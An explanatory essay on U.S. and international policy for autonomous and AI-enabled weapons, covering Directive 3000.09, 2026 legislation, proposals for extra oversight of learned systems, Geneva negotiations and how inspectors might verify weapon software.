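The Pentagon last revised Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in January 2023. Under the Directive, a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself is autonomous, while a semi-autonomous one can engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A drone that pursues a tank chosen by its pilot is semi-autonomous. A drone whose software chooses the tank is autonomous, even if both drones use the same image model.

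The boundary is less clear for groups. One of the Directive's examples is a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical drone swarm launched at a formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. At 40 kilometres per hour, each could be 13 kilometres away, within an area of about 560 square kilometres. If the drones search that area for tanks and hit whichever ones they find, it is doubtful that an operator selected those targets. The Directive doesn't specify how tightly a group must be defined.

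A weapon's category also depends on how an armed force uses it. Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole attack by itself under supervision. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decided whether to engage each target. An inspector who examined only the hardware and software could put the drone in the wrong category.

The Directive requires every weapon to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This doesn't require a human in the loop, because a commander can exercise judgment beforehand by choosing the weapon, the area and the time, and then let the weapon select its targets. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible, because the right level depends on the weapon and its surroundings. That flexibility is reasonable for a ship's last-ditch defensive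 gun, which would be useless if someone had to approve each shot. But Simmons-Edler and colleagues object that the standard often lacks any measure of how much judgment is enough, so it is hard to show that a weapon has failed to meet it.

Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before units receive them. They check testing, safety and legality, among other things. The Directive also calls for a new review after a "substantial" change to a model. According to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, the Directive doesn't define "substantial" or specify how often a model that keeps learning must be retested. Engineers can list the lines they changed in a hand-written program, but retraining can alter millions of parameters at once, and the number altered is a poor guide to how differently the weapon will behave.

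### The rewrite of 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). It also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to review and update Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so it is unknown whether the revision will treat learned systems separately.

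In June the Senate Armed Services Committee added sections on autonomous weapons and military AI to the annual defence policy bill. Liang (2026) explains in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that these sections would write the Directive's review process into law and specify what human judgment requires. Operators would need to be able to supervise a system, receive enough data to monitor it, and stop it or take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would have to keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

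The committee also wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. The bill described in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) is narrower than the headline suggests. It would ban using AI to launch nuclear weapons, but it would ban lethal autonomous force only where "appropriate levels of human judgment" are missing. An autonomous weapon that passed its reviews would remain legal.

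Most of the committee's language follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. It sorts autonomous weapons into two "levels of human judgment". Level 1 covers weapons that pose little or no risk to life if they malfunction, and level 2 covers the rest. The levels measure how dangerous a failure would be and don't specify what a person must do to prevent it.

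One exception in the Coons–Reed bill would let the Pentagon use a weapon that nobody continuously monitors if the defence secretary found it safer and more reliable for its purpose than the supervised alternatives. The secretary would have to notify the defence committees in Congress, and any of them could block the exception by objecting within 30 days. This is a sensible way to handle drones that lose their radio link, because the secretary would have to compare real options instead of assuming that supervision is always better. But the comparison would need to include the civilians each weapon might hit, because if it counted only completed missions, almost any unsupervised drone would look better under heavy jamming.

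None of this was law by 8 December. On 23 July, the Senate withdrew a motion to take up its version, according to BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service. The House had passed its version a day earlier. That version started from a committee text that required the Pentagon to update the Directive but gave it more freedom over the contents. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers had not settled all their differences.

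### A separate test for learned weapons

Simmons-Edler and colleagues think that rules written for conventional autonomous weapons do not address the particular ways in which learned systems fail. They propose extra oversight for any military system that meets two criteria:

1. The system needs machine learning to function, and this creates risks such as misidentifying targets or getting worse in unfamiliar places.
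2. At least one capability that depends on machine learning contributes to decisions or advice about lethal force, with some autonomy, whether or not a person supervises it.

The first criterion is narrower than the Directive's definition because it leaves out weapons that work by rules alone, and the second is broader because it includes advice. Four systems show how the results differ.

| System | Category under the Directive | Needs machine learning? | Learned part affects the use of force? | Extra oversight under the two-part test? |
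|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Arguably autonomous | No | There is no learned part | No |
| Drone that follows a vehicle its pilot chose | Semi-autonomous | Depends on the tracker | Yes, if the tracker is learned | Depends on the tracker |
| Drone whose image model chooses the vehicle | Autonomous | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Language model that ranks targets for an officer | Not a weapon | Yes | Yes, through advice | Yes |

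Harpy is an Israeli drone from around 1990 that searches for radar signals and dives into their source. Simmons-Edler and colleagues exclude it because its simple tracking functions behave predictably. Harpy's response to a signal is predictable, but the effects of an attack also depend on where the radar is, and Harpy would respond the same way to a radar on a hilltop and one beside a hospital.

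The drone that follows a target its pilot has chosen is the hardest case. If its tracker combines pixel matching with a neural network, the manufacturer could argue that the network is helpful but not necessary. A reviewer could settle this by switching the network off and repeating the flight tests. If the drone then regularly loses its targets, the network is necessary in practice.

Including advisers is the proposal's greatest strength. A system like Maven can influence thousands of strikes without firing anything, so a definition limited to weapons would leave it out. But the test would not have covered the probable source of the error in Minab, an old database entry. The test would also exclude an adviser that ranked targets by a hand-written formula, even if officers approved its suggestions as quickly as a learned system's.

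Simmons-Edler and colleagues also propose outright bans on AI that makes nuclear launch decisions, even under human oversight, and on "AI generals", which give orders to soldiers. The second ban is hard to define, since an officer who passes on a program's plans unread is hardly in command. For everything else, they want performance standards, such as how far accuracy may fall in an unfamiliar environment, rather than a requirement that engineers explain each decision. They see British guidance from 2024 as a better start than the Directive. The guidance proposes certification and outside audits but isn't binding.

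### What governments want in Geneva

Governments discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva, under a treaty on conventional weapons. In 2023 the UN set a goal of a binding agreement by 2026, which governments have missed, partly because they disagree about definitions.

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, proposed banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the types of target, the area and duration of an attack, and the presence of civilians, and a requirement that people be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off.

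The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons depends on their effects, not directly on their software. A drone with an opaque image model might have fairly predictable effects if it searched an empty stretch of desert for ten minutes, but far less predictable effects in a town, where most of the vehicles it examined would be civilian. A rule-based weapon could also fail the test if its criteria were as broad as those Patriot applied to the Tornado. This makes the ICRC's approach fairer than a ban on machine learning, but governments would still have to agree on how predictable a weapon must be. Without a maximum failure rate and an agreed way to measure it, each government could declare its own weapons predictable.

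China has proposed banning a much smaller group. In a 2022 working paper, it described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons by five features: they are lethal, operate without human control for the whole of their task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn from their surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. Commentators usually take this to mean that a weapon must have all five. On that reading, either an off switch or parameters that stay fixed after training would be enough to make a weapon acceptable. The Russian Molniya drones found in Zaporizhzhia had no antenna through which an operator could stop them, but they would probably fall outside the ban because nothing known about them suggests that they learned in flight.

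Simmons-Edler and colleagues criticise thresholds of this kind because they exclude most weapons that armed forces already have or will have soon. A narrow ban like the one China favours is easier to agree on, but if it affects almost no existing weapons, it would do little about the errors those weapons make now.

The United States and Russia have resisted new binding rules. They argue that the laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons and that governments can enforce them through their own reviews. This is partly right, since attacking civilians is illegal whatever the weapon, but those laws don't specify how many tests a learned recogniser needs or when it must be tested again after retraining. A national review can fill that gap only if its standards are strict, and other governments usually can't see the results.

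On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text, and that governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had wanted a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. If negotiators keep the definition that the expert group adopted in September, the rules will cover both rule-based and learned weapons. They will probably leave out targeting advisers, which don't engage targets themselves.

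### Software that changes after approval

Any rule that relies on inspecting a weapon must account for the possibility that engineers will load different software afterwards. This is easier to manage inside one country, where the same government controls the testers and the weapons. When testers approve a model, they can compute a cryptographic hash, a short code derived from the whole file. Changing a single parameter produces a different code, so a unit can check before a mission that its drones carry the approved version.

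Improvements are a greater problem than cheating in this case. Ukrainian developers retrain their models as the enemy introduces new decoys, and a rule that took a year to approve each version would leave soldiers with outdated software. The Coons–Reed bill treats an approval as valid for three years and extends it to any "substantially similar variant". It also requires appropriate tests of later changes. If a company retrained its model every month, there would be 36 versions in those three years. Ruling out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, so testing every version to that standard would take

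36 × 3,000 = 108,000 trials.

Simulators and stored images could supply many of these, but someone has to keep the test images current and hidden from the developers. The Senate committee would give responsibility for realistic testing to a Pentagon office whose budget the administration proposed to cut by two-thirds, according to Liang.

A method that takes less work would be to run the old and new versions on the same large set of scenes and order a full review if they select different targets too often. This would define "substantial" by the system's behaviour. It would miss new errors in scenes outside the set, so testers would need to add recent footage from the front.

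Between rival states, a hash is much less useful. It proves that the file shown to inspectors is the approved one, but it can't prove that the drones in a depot run that file. Inspectors could read the software directly from randomly chosen drones. If a share x of them carry forbidden software and inspectors check n, the chance of finding at least one is roughly

1 − (1 − x)ⁿ.

If 10 per cent of the drones have been altered and inspectors check 30 at random, they have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one altered drone. This assumes that the inspectors arrive without warning and can read the drones' memory. A host with a few hours' notice could restore the approved software on every drone, and few armed forces would give a rival that much access to their weapons.

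### Can inspectors recognise a learned system?

A law that applies only to learned weapons has to define "learned". An engineer with the weapon's files can usually tell whether it is learned, because a neural network consists mostly of long lists of numbers, while hand-written code contains instructions a person can read. Someone who can only watch the weapon fly can't tell reliably.

Even with full access to a system, the distinction between learned and rule-based designs can produce odd results. ACAS Xu's neural network gives much the same collision-avoidance advice as the table it approximates, yet a law based on how systems are built would apply only to the network. A company could also convert a small trained model into thousands of if–then statements that nobody wrote and that would be as hard to check as the original model.

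A better definition would count a weapon as learned if a training process set the thresholds or parameters that determine what it attacks, whatever form the final program takes. Development records would show this. The Pentagon can demand those records from its suppliers, but a foreign inspector probably couldn't.

Rules based on function avoid this problem but are hard to check. Outsiders can't easily see whether an Altius drone is waiting for an operator's approval or attacking by itself, because a change of operating policy alone can switch it between the two. Limits on hardware, which Hickey favours, are easier to check. They could cover the number of launchers, the size of the explosive charge and where an armed force bases the weapons. But they are cruder, because they restrict supervised weapons as much as unsupervised ones.

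Records can help after an attack, as the Aegis data did in 1988. The Senate committee's requirement to record the reasons for selecting a target would serve the same purpose. A small drone that explodes destroys its own memory, so it would have to transmit the record first, and jamming might prevent that. A government could also refuse to release the records, as the Pentagon has done with its report on Minab. Such records would be most useful to an armed force that wants to find its own mistakes.

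### Weapons that use only rules

The main evidence against singling out learned weapons is the Patriot missile system's misidentification of a Tornado jet. The system used hand-written rules, so the two-part test would not have required extra oversight.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose a test that adds oversight for learned systems and keeps the existing rules for others, so a Patriot-like weapon would still need legal reviews and ordinary testing. But ordinary rules can have large gaps for such weapons. The Coons–Reed bill exempts operator-supervised systems that defend against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one at a time, as long as the systems target equipment and not people. Patriot's missile defence seems to fit that description. The exemption depends on function, so a new air-defence system with a learned classifier could also qualify.

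The exemption makes sense if it only spares crews from approving each interception. It is much harder to justify if it also waives testing whether operators can recognise the system's mistakes, a test Patriot crews had never been given.

Laws would be better if they set the same requirements for supervision, crew training and limits on area and time for every weapon that selects targets, and added tests for distribution shift and tests after retraining where the software is learned. A rule-based weapon and a learned replacement would both need trials with friendly and civilian aircraft whose transponders have failed, but only the learned one would need tests after retraining, because rule-based weapons aren't retrained.

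The Senate committee's proposed record of failures and near misses would also be useful for both kinds of weapon. Through such a record, the Patriot crews' instructors could have received the system's early test results, if someone had been responsible for acting on them.
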